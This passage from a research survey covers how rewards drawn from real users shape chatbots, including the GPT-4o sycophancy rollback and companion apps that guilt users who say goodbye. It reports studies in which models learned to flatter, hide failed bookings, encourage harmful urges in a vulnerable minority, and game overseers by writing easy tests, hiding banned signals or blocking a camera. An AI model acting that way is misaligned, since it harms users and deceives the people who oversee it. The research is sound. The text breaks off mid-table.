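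The main trial had 2,028 UK adults, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (unchanged) to +1. They also randomised the topic (personal wellbeing or UK policy) and whether the model remembered earlier sessions. People talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A second trial gave 1,506 other people a single session and surveyed them about a month later.

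The table compares the two relationship-seeking strengths with the two relationship-avoiding ones. Differences are in points on a 0–100 scale, except in the last two rows, which use standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Difference | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change |
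| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell, and faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose, and faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for the starting level |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | Compared at the end, allowing for the starting level |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (not significant) | Compared at the end, allowing for the starting level |

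As the weeks passed, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less but grew more attached to them and sadder about parting. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

Appeal, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a strength of about +0.5 and were lower at +1. The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale. The median model from 2025 scored +0.28, already close to the most appealing strength.

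The evidence for attachment is largely self-reported. As a behavioural check, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. On average, though, relationship-seeking models received no more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding ones. The researchers paid participants to return, so the trial doesn't show who would have come back by choice.

### Which kind of rapport to reward

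Rewarding a model for how much users like it after one session would favour a moderately relationship-seeking model and overstate its value, because 62% of the advantage in engagement had disappeared by the twentieth session. Preference training usually collects ratings within a single session. Rewarding users' sadness at parting from the model would also favour such a model, more strongly each week. Rewarding helpfulness or users' wellbeing would barely favour it.

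The emotion score in *RLVER* most resembles the mood measure that Kirk and colleagues took right after conversations. Relationship-seeking models improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than relationship-avoiding ones, but the benefit faded over the month and had no detectable effect on their emotional health. A model could therefore earn the *RLVER* reward in every session without doing the user any lasting good.

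Attachment is also a poor measure of rapport. People can trust an adviser and feel at ease with them without missing them between appointments. Of the trial's measures, comfort with sharing personal thoughts is the closest to trust, and relationship-seeking raised it by only 2.5 points. Rewarding that comfort alone would still be risky, because a model could gain by getting users to share personal details it has no use for. A better reward would count a disclosure only if it led to better help later, for instance when a worry the user mentions on Monday changes the advice they get on Thursday.

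Such a reward should also depend on accuracy. On a standard test, Kirk and colleagues' model gave sycophantic answers 36.9% of the time at a strength of −1.5 and 88.6% at +1.5. Fine-tuning on warmer replies had similar drawbacks, so a reward based only on how close users feel to a model could train it to agree with their mistakes.

Wellbeing is closer to what developers should want, but it changes too little and too slowly to be useful for scoring single replies. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations with 80% power would require about 6,300 people per version, or somewhat fewer after adjusting for how they felt at the start. Wellbeing is more practical as an independent check on finished versions, as MindEval was for the counselling model. If users' fondness for each new version kept rising while their wellbeing stayed flat, developers would have reason to suspect that training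 was exploiting the measure of rapport.

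## Rewards from real users: ratings, conversation length and return visits

A company with a chatbot in use can take its rewards from what people actually do, without a simulated user or a model's guess about their feelings. Each signal partly measures usefulness, but other things can raise it too:

| Signal | Typical wait | What can raise it besides usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | Seconds | Praise, agreement, a cheerful tone |
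| Another message | Minutes | A teasing hint, a needless question, a confusing answer |
| A long session | Hours | Entertainment, slow progress, pressure to stay |
| A return visit | Days to months | Habit, attachment, a problem left unsolved |

The wait for a signal also affects how developers can use it. Users give a heart to a single reply, so developers can train a reward model to predict which replies earn hearts. A return visit may follow hundreds of replies, and any one of them has little effect on it. Detecting a rise in the return rate from 50% to 50.5% with 80% power takes about 157,000 people per version. That is far too many for scoring single replies, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can easily compare two finished models this way. In the best-documented cases, developers trained on the signals that arrive quickly and used the slower ones to choose between versions.

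### Hearts and goodbyes

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's assistant using the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which replies would get one, then added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They trained models with three weights for this score and tested each model on real users, with at least a million prompts per model.

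| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The two models trained on hearts became more cheerful, and they also started to end conversations. People often give a heart to sign off, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. Both models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, the user said hello partway through a chat and the model answered that it had been nice chatting.

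Rewards from real users therefore don't always favour longer conversations. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. That correlation doesn't mean that a model trained to collect hearts will bring people back, since people who already like the product may both give more hearts and return more often.

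### How Chai's labels extended the horizon

Researchers were using live conversations to improve chatbots well before ChatGPT. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*, Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017) described a chatbot, built for an Amazon competition, that chose its replies from the outputs of 22 simpler programs. They trained the selection system partly on recorded conversations with real users, and took the chatbot's high number of turns per dialogue as a sign that people found it engaging.

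Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters, published a much larger test. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. Their system works in four steps:

1. The company logs conversations and splits each one into partial conversations, one ending at each reply.
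2. It labels the reply according to what the user did afterwards.
3. A small reward model learns to predict the label from the reply and the text just before it.
4. In a live chat, GPT-J writes four candidate replies, and the system sends the one with the highest score.

One label records whether the user kept talking. For reply $r_i$ and the conversation before it, $h_i$,

$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the user sent at least } K \text{ more messages} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad R(h_i, r_i) = P(y_i = 1 \mid h_i, r_i)$$

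The reward model scores a reply using only the conversation so far, but the score predicts what comes later, so it is in effect an estimate of the reply's Q-value for the chatbot in the logs. The horizon depends on how long the developers wait before they write the label. With $K = 2$, it is two user messages. If they waited a month and recorded whether the user was still active, the same reward model could score single replies by their predicted effect on return visits, though the predictions would be far noisier. Even within a conversation, Irvine and colleagues found that raising $K$ from 1 to 2 improved results, but raising it to 4 or 8 didn't help further.

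Like a simulator trained on logs of return visits, such a forecast may reflect correlation rather than cause. A user's talkativeness alone doesn't bias the choice among the four candidates, because it raises all their scores. But if the logged chatbot flirted mostly with people who would have stayed anyway, the reward model may score flirtatious replies too highly.

The system never changes GPT-J's parameters, but selection can still change what users see a great deal. Suppose 20% of the model's candidate replies end with a teasing hint, and the reward model always prefers those. With four candidates, the chance that at least one contains a hint is

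$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 0.59$$

so users would see a hint in 59% of replies. With 16 candidates they would see one in 97%. Irvine and colleagues found that going from 4 to 16 candidates made conversations about 14% longer.

A 30-day retention test then compared three labels, giving each version its own group of at least 10,000 new users. The changes are relative to GPT-J without a reward model. A "retry" is a request for a different reply.

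| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, these gains would raise the figure to 11.2%, 12.5% and 13.0%. The relative gains have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the last two labels may be equally good, but predicting continuation alone looks worse.

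Predicting retries doubled the gain in retention but barely lengthened conversations, so the longest conversations did not bring the most people back. One explanation is that bad replies affect whether people return more than gripping ones do. The star ratings fit this explanation. A reward model trained to avoid one-star and two-star replies lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one trained to aim for four stars, the maximum, lengthened them by only 1.2%.

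The retention gains show that better replies can bring people back later, but not that the system had learned to plan for the next visit, because none of these labels recorded whether the user returned. The gains don't show rapport either, since user behavior can change for reasons unrelated to how people feel about the character. For example, adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

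### Fifteen rounds at Meta

Irvine and colleagues hoped to repeat the cycle, training on conversations from the improved chatbot. Meta has repeated this kind of cycle with the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the model and state that the goal was to increase engagement.

Engagement influenced each version in three ways. Annotators compared replies by how engaging they were, and these comparisons supplied the main reward. Two smaller models predicted whether a user would continue within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and Meta used these predictions to pick replies for fine-tuning. Meta also ran a seven-day A/B test, giving the new version to randomly chosen users while others kept the old one.

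The reinforcement learning itself was single-turn, so what users did came in only through the labels, the fresh histories and the choice of versions.

Meta tracked two measures in the A/B tests. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all:

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with } S_i > 0}$$

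where $S_i$ is user $i$'s total use during the week. Depth can rise without anyone talking more. If 25 people send 5 messages each and 25 send 25, the average is 15. If ten of the light users then give up, it rises to 17.5. Breadth would fall in that case, so the two measures have to be read together.

Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch improved both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. The exception was version 12, where depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. The reward model trained on user conversations had scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50 to 65%, and its use of emoji had risen sharply. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited the reward model's errors, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. The longer test could reveal this fault in the shorter signal because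 the fault made people use the product less.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind, the flawed version did well in the A/B test. OpenAI published an account a week later. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in The New York Times, added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

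In an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them down to a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees.

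The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought something was off. A member of the team told the reporters that the model was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' response over the testers' impressions.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon complained that the model's flattery was absurd. For example, when asked about a café serving soggy cereal, it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

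The two accounts make it possible to separate what OpenAI trained from what it selected:

| Stage | Signal from users | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | One reply |
| Choosing HH | Preference between replies, daily return | One reply, several days |
| Rollback | Complaints and early usage | A few days after launch |

Both accounts connect the flattery to the ratings. OpenAI says the ratings probably helped weaken the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that return visits were ever a training reward. Return visits affected the outcome by helping HH beat the other candidates.

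It is less clear why people returned to HH more often. Flattery may have drawn them back, but the update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and more recent information, and either change could have made it more useful. The cause of its eagerness to prolong conversations is also unclear. Rewarding ratings doesn't necessarily produce it, since Meta's reward for hearts had the opposite effect. OpenAI could narrow down the causes by training the same candidate without the ratings and repeating the A/B test.

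The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Fortune, guessed that flattering answers win side-by-side comparisons but become unbearable when they are everywhere. The daily returns to HH show that it did well in more than side-by-side comparisons. Its appeal could still have faded with time, as that of relationship-seeking models did over four weeks in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, and a short A/B test would have missed such a decline.

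### A/B testing as a weak optimiser

As HH illustrates, a company that launches updates only when return visits hold up or improve is optimising for return visits, even if no training objective includes them. Any update to a language model changes many behaviours, including ones that nobody meant to change, and some of these changes will affect whether people come back. If the company keeps the updates that do well on this measure, behaviours that bring people back will accumulate, whether or not they help anyone.

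Krueger and colleagues studied the same structure, in which an outer selection loop revealed incentives that ordinary training had left hidden. This structure also resembles reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1, where the model changes after a success and stays the same after a failure.

Proponents of the argument concede that the pressure is weak, and in late 2025 they doubted that it had shaped models much yet. A decision to launch or not carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among five candidates carries about 2.3 bits. By comparison, Chai's reward models learned from up to 24 million labelled replies.

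A few bits can still matter if the candidates differ enough. Suppose their true effects on the return rate are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Picking the best of five then raises the return rate by 1.16 points on average. Ten such rounds would raise it by nearly 12 points if the candidates varied as much in every round and the tests were free of error. Real gains would be smaller, because tests are noisy and companies also choose on cost, safety and ability.

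A/B tests also measure the combined effect of all the changes in an update. A company can't tell from them whether people came back for better answers or for more flattery, so it can end up keeping an unwelcome habit along with a real improvement. The rollback of HH shows how hard it is to separate the two afterwards. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had also described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

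A/B testing could select for behaviour that brings users back, whether or not the model wants them to return. To test whether it does so at users' expense, a company could check whether the versions it launched ask more needless questions, or admit ignorance less often, than the ones it rejected.

### What companies say they optimise

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company does not aim to hold people's attention, and cares less about how long they spend in the product than about whether they did what they came to do. It says less time is often a sign that the product worked. But OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. The statement doesn't say whether OpenAI uses those figures in training, in choosing between versions, or only in business reports.

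Return visits are a better measure of usefulness than time spent, because a quick, correct answer can make users more likely to come back while reducing the time they spend. But return visits are still ambiguous, because people can come to want a model more while liking it less, as some did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

Commercial pressure on this measure has been strong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and that a linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Staff can meet such a goal by making the product more useful, but it also gives them a reason to favour whichever version brings people back.

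Not all of OpenAI's later changes encourage longer conversations. In May 2026 it released a default model that avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when people want casual advice, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*. The model also draws more on past chats, files and connected email. Users then have less to repeat, which makes returning more useful and switching to a competitor harder, even if the model's warmth stays the same.

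By October 2026, OpenAI was responding to public concern with figures on how long teenagers use ChatGPT. It said that they spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average, and that fewer than 2% of them talk to it for more than three hours without a break (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). A low average gives little information about the heaviest users, and neither figure shows how often teenagers return or why.

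Companies that make social chatbots have been more direct. Meta's researchers named engagement as their target in March 2026, and Chai's wrote in 2023 that companies will often want to optimise retention as the overall measure. Nie and colleagues describe the development of conversational models in general as largely opaque, and too little is public about most companion apps to show which signals they train on.

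### When a companion won't say goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with an artificial character. Many earn money from subscriptions or advertising, which gives their makers a motive to keep people talking, and some characters resist when a user tries to leave.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye and recorded the reply. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for instance, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something worth staying for or ignored the goodbye.

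| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The researchers then tried five of these tactics on 1,161 adults who had talked with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes. After each participant said goodbye, the companion sent one scripted reply, and the participant could leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows results from both experiments.

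| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

A reward for further messages would favour all five tactics over a neutral goodbye. A reward for return visits has a longer horizon and would probably discourage the crudest tactics (the grab, the demand and the plea), if people who say they would quit actually do. It might not discourage the hint, the subtlest tactic, which kept people longest and did not make them significantly more likely to say they would quit.

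These extra messages are also poor evidence of rapport. The hint worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. The researchers traced its effect to curiosity and found no sign that enjoyment contributed. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) found similar behaviour in longer relationships. They interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. Chatbots ended their turns with another question, repeatedly asked whether the user loved them, and complained about human partners. One threatened suicide when a user wanted to break up.

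Chen and Hiniker interpret these patterns as designs that serve the companies' interests. The companies do profit when users stay, but neither study examined how the models were trained. Another user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a figure with a mental illness from a book. A model that imitates such a character well might make that threat even if training had never rewarded it for keeping users. Several participants had formed their relationships with general assistants not designed for romance, such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

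The comparison between apps doesn't settle the cause either. Flourish, which never tried to keep the user, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, so its purpose may explain the difference. But it also has a single supportive character, while most of the others offer many different ones. Chai has published the most direct evidence of selecting replies for engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of such attempts among the other five apps. Its models may have changed a great deal since 2023.

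A chatbot's clingy reply to a user's goodbye could come from fiction in the pretraining data, the character's description, the company's instructions, annotators' taste for drama, a reward for continued chat or selection by A/B tests. A company could separate these causes by testing the same character and user goodbyes on its base model, on the model before and after training on user signals, and on the versions that lost its A/B tests. If the clingy replies appeared only after training on user signals, that training would be the likely cause. If the base model already produced them, imitation of the pretraining data would be enough to explain them, although later rewards could still have made them more common.

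## Influencing the user to earn reward, and ways to remove the incentive

When a reward depends on how a user reacts, a model can earn more of it by giving better replies or by changing the user so that the same replies get a better reaction. For example, someone who has come to rely on a chatbot may give a thumbs-up to "I'm glad you came back", a message they would have ignored a month earlier. Ratings, further messages and return visits can't be used to tell these two apart, because they don't include the reason for the user's reaction.

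*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses "feedback gaming" to mean exploiting a weakness the user already has, such as a liking for agreement. It keeps the older term "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to the user, such as new preferences or values. Tampering is harder to judge because it changes the person who would judge it, whereas gaming is easy to condemn once someone notices it.

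### Whose preferences should count

Reinforcement learning normally assumes a reward function that stays the same. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. They give the person a "cognitive state" $\theta$, which covers anything that affects their judgment, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change $\theta$, and the same action can score differently under a different $\theta$. An objective that adds up the person's reactions as they happen is then

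$$R_{\theta_1}(a_1) + R_{\theta_2}(a_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(a_H)$$

where $a_t$ is the system's action at step $t$, $R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$ is how the person judges it in their state at that moment, and $H$ is the horizon.

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. Bob dislikes the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives each later one +100. Showing one at every step over a horizon of $H$ steps earns $-100 + 100(H-1)$, so converting Bob earns positive total reward whenever $H$ is greater than two. The original Bob would never want the system to do this, but the converted Bob always would, even if he were to change back. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" when no single policy is best by the standards of every state the person could be in.

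We can't tell from the numbers which Bob is right. The same numbers could describe welcome influence, such as a teacher getting a reluctant student to enjoy mathematics. Rapport raises the same difficulty. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking models made people more interested in AI companionship. Someone who wanted a tool in the first week and a companion in the fourth might give opposite judgments in those two weeks of the model that changed their mind.

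Researchers have disagreed about whether short horizons prevent this kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a shorter horizon:

- It rules out influence that takes more steps than the horizon covers.
- It can make influence unprofitable, because the cost comes first and the gain arrives too late to count.
- It can hide later harm. Clickbait wins a click today and loses the user's trust afterwards, so only a longer horizon counts against it.

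They also prove a result for a simple class of cases in which a person can change once and never change back. If the changed person would give a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged person ever could, then changing them is optimal whenever the horizon is long enough.

### Manipulation within one or two turns

Williams and colleagues tested how readily a model learns such behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeated a cycle of four steps until the ratings stopped rising:

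1. The current model talks with simulated users.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10, and the conversation's score is the average rating.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations become thumbs-up examples, and the bottom sixteenth become thumbs-down examples.
4. Training makes the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. It uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that needs only good and bad examples, not pairs of replies to the same prompt.

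The conversations began from about 128,000 different openings in four settings:

| Setting | What the user brings | Model turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | 1 | To encourage the urge |
| Booking help | A request for a booking, which fails without the user seeing the error | 2 | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
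| Advice on an action | Doubt about trying something risky, such as smoking | 2 | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's views | 1 | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model almost always behaved acceptably, with some exceptions in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few training cycles. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

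The model learned to manipulate users in conversations that gave it at most two turns. In therapy talk, it wrote only one reply, which was enough because it could influence the user's rating of that reply. The advice setting is closer to long-horizon strategy, since the first reply could affect whether the user went ahead with an action, and users who did had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps. They found no significant increase in harmful behaviour, but training was unstable, so they suspect that their method was too weak to exploit the extra turns.

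Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. In a conversation with a man who was thinking of taking methamphetamine to get through his shifts, it planned to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". Its training had rewarded ratings of single replies, not return visits, so the stated motive doesn't match the incentive. That motive may have come from text about clingy or dishonest therapists. The prompt had also pressed the model to explain its motives at length, and Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply.

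### Targeting a small minority

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues considered this least realistic for therapy conversations, so they repeated that setting with a mixed population. Some users were described as if they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded replies that encouraged their harmful urges. The others seemed independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful urges in those users and to behave properly with the rest.

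A simple calculation shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 5. Encouraging everybody changes the average rating by

$$0.02 \times 4 - 0.98 \times 5 = -4.82$$

while encouraging only the susceptible users changes it by +0.08. Training therefore favours telling the two groups apart. A company that watched only the average rating would hardly notice, since 0.08 points is a small change. If the model is unsure about a user, encouragement pays once the chance that the user is susceptible exceeds 5/9, or about 56%.

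Selecting extreme conversations may also contribute. If the positive examples are the top sixteenth of conversations across all users, 2% of users can supply up to 32% of them.

The model could identify susceptible users without reading that they were gullible. In other versions, with equal numbers of both kinds of user, it learned that people who liked red were susceptible and people who liked blue were not. When both kinds of user opened with identical messages, it could tell them apart only by how they responded, yet it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. A second turn can thus help a model identify users it can manipulate, as well as find out what a user needs.

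### How realistic are the simulated users?

Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, since the booking tool always fails and risky actions always turn out well at first. They explain that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not how often it would. They also argue that real feedback has similar flaws, because people like to hear that they are right, rate replies before the harm appears, and can't see everything a chatbot does. Manipulation can emerge even if only a few users give such feedback, provided the model can recognise them.

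The 2% result is a good answer to the objection that most people are sensible, but it covers only therapy talk. The susceptible users there also reliably rewarded bad advice, whereas real susceptible users would be less consistent and harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues did not test real users, citing cost and ethical problems.

*Position* (2026), which argues for optimising models for users' wellbeing, describes reports of people in "delusional spirals" who told a chatbot they were frightened or unsure about what they were experiencing. The chatbot kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting ordinary explanations. These reports make it more plausible that some real users respond as the simulated ones did, but they don't show which stage of training caused the chatbot's behaviour.

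### Safety data, filters and instructions

One possible remedy is to mix ordinary safety training into every cycle. Williams and colleagues added preference data about helpful and harmless replies, up to 75% of the training examples, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It improved the models' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had barely detected the problem in the first place. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. A developer could therefore add safety data, see better test results and release a model that still encouraged vulnerable users.

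Another remedy is to have a second model read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for this and tried a general prompt, a written list of principles, a five-point scale of harm with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

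The filter failed in two ways. In therapy talk and political questions, it caught most harmful conversations, but the model learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that passed. In the booking and advice settings, the filter missed subtle steering. In the booking setting, it had access to the failed booking, and its instructions listed hiding such errors as an example of deception. With filtering, the booking model stopped claiming false successes and instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip.

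Instructions to be honest have limits too. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The models behaved this way even when instructed to remain truthful.

All three remedies leave the reward unchanged. A model can still earn more reward by influencing the user, so training tends to reinforce whatever form of influence a remedy misses.

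### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". This method credits an action only with $r_t + v_t$, its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, rather than with the return, which includes later rewards.

The overseer bases approval on how much they expect the action to help later, without seeing what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in the causal framework of Everitt and colleagues, that a model trained this way has no control incentive on later situations or rewards. It can still gain by making its current action look good to the overseer.

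The MONA experiments used three settings, none of which involved conversation with a user. In the first, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. Nationality predicted the right answer, so ordinary training taught the model to hide it in the tone of the text. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality. The third was a game on a grid, in which ordinary training taught an agent to block a camera and score twice.

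MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a frozen model finished the loan task, the hidden signals came back, because the tone of the rewritten text swayed the frozen model too. They rank sources of approval from an overseer's own prediction, which is among the safest, to actual outcomes, which recreate ordinary training. Simulating the rest of the episode with the model itself is near the unsafe end. By that ranking, CollabLLM's method of scoring a reply by its simulated continuations would lose most of the protection.

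MONA would help with only some of the behaviour that Williams and colleagues found. In the advice setting, a first reply that pushed the user towards a risky action would no longer get credit for the higher ratings that followed. In therapy talk, the model's reward for a reply was the user's rating of that reply, so MONA would leave the incentive in place unless the developer also replaced the user's rating. Farquhar and colleagues themselves say that MONA can't solve sycophancy in individual replies.

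The drawback of MONA is that a model won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, whose mistakes they consider easier to detect and correct.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect overseer in the grid game with classifiers trained to predict good and bad behaviour. In the published results for that game, agents given ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs, while agents trained using MONA with a perfect overseer never did and completed the task properly 99.9% of the time. The best version with classifiers also never blocked the camera, but it completed the task only 11.9% of the time. Both results are hard to interpret because it trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and so had little chance to learn either the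 task or how to cheat.

### Asking for feedback after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, address the problem MONA leaves open, which is that a user may rate a reply highly because it gave them false hopes. An immediate rating depends partly on what the user expects to happen, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the rating comes later:

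1. The chatbot advises a simulated user.
2. The user decides what to do.
3. A separate model simulates the result, such as whether a television has the resolution the user needed.
4. The user rates the chatbot with that result in view.

The simulation can be imperfect as long as it does not depend on what the chatbot said, because a false claim then cannot improve the simulated result.

Liang and colleagues compared training on immediate ratings with training on hindsight ratings for shopping, restaurant and course advice. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered the real value of the advice, while training on hindsight ratings raised both. They then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. They scored true utility as −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and, for buying a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable product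 divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A thumbs-up is a poor guide here because, as the first row shows, people rated the two chatbots almost equally until they found out what they had bought.

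These results from real people are the best evidence for any of the remedies, but the task was simple. The researchers told participants what they needed, gave them a few set questions to choose from, and provided prepared answers. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer situations with many stages would need a more adaptive simulation.

Farquhar and colleagues object that hindsight ratings depend on outcomes, so a model could learn to manipulate the outcomes over several steps, as in their loan experiment with the frozen model. They would use foresight ratings instead and address sycophancy separately. Hindsight ratings more directly address the cause of the manipulation that Williams and colleagues observed in single replies. For example, a user who gave a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encouraged their gambling might withdraw it after losing the money. The objection is stronger when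 the model interacts with the user over a long relationship.

Asking for feedback in hindsight also fails if the person's standards have changed. The shoppers' needs stayed the same, so they could still recognize a bad purchase afterwards. Bob would thank the system if asked for his opinion at the end, because he would be judging it by the standards he held after his conversion.

### Objectives that leave out changes in the user

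An objective could instead specify which version of a person judges each action. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find a fault in each:

| Rule | Main fault |
|---|---|
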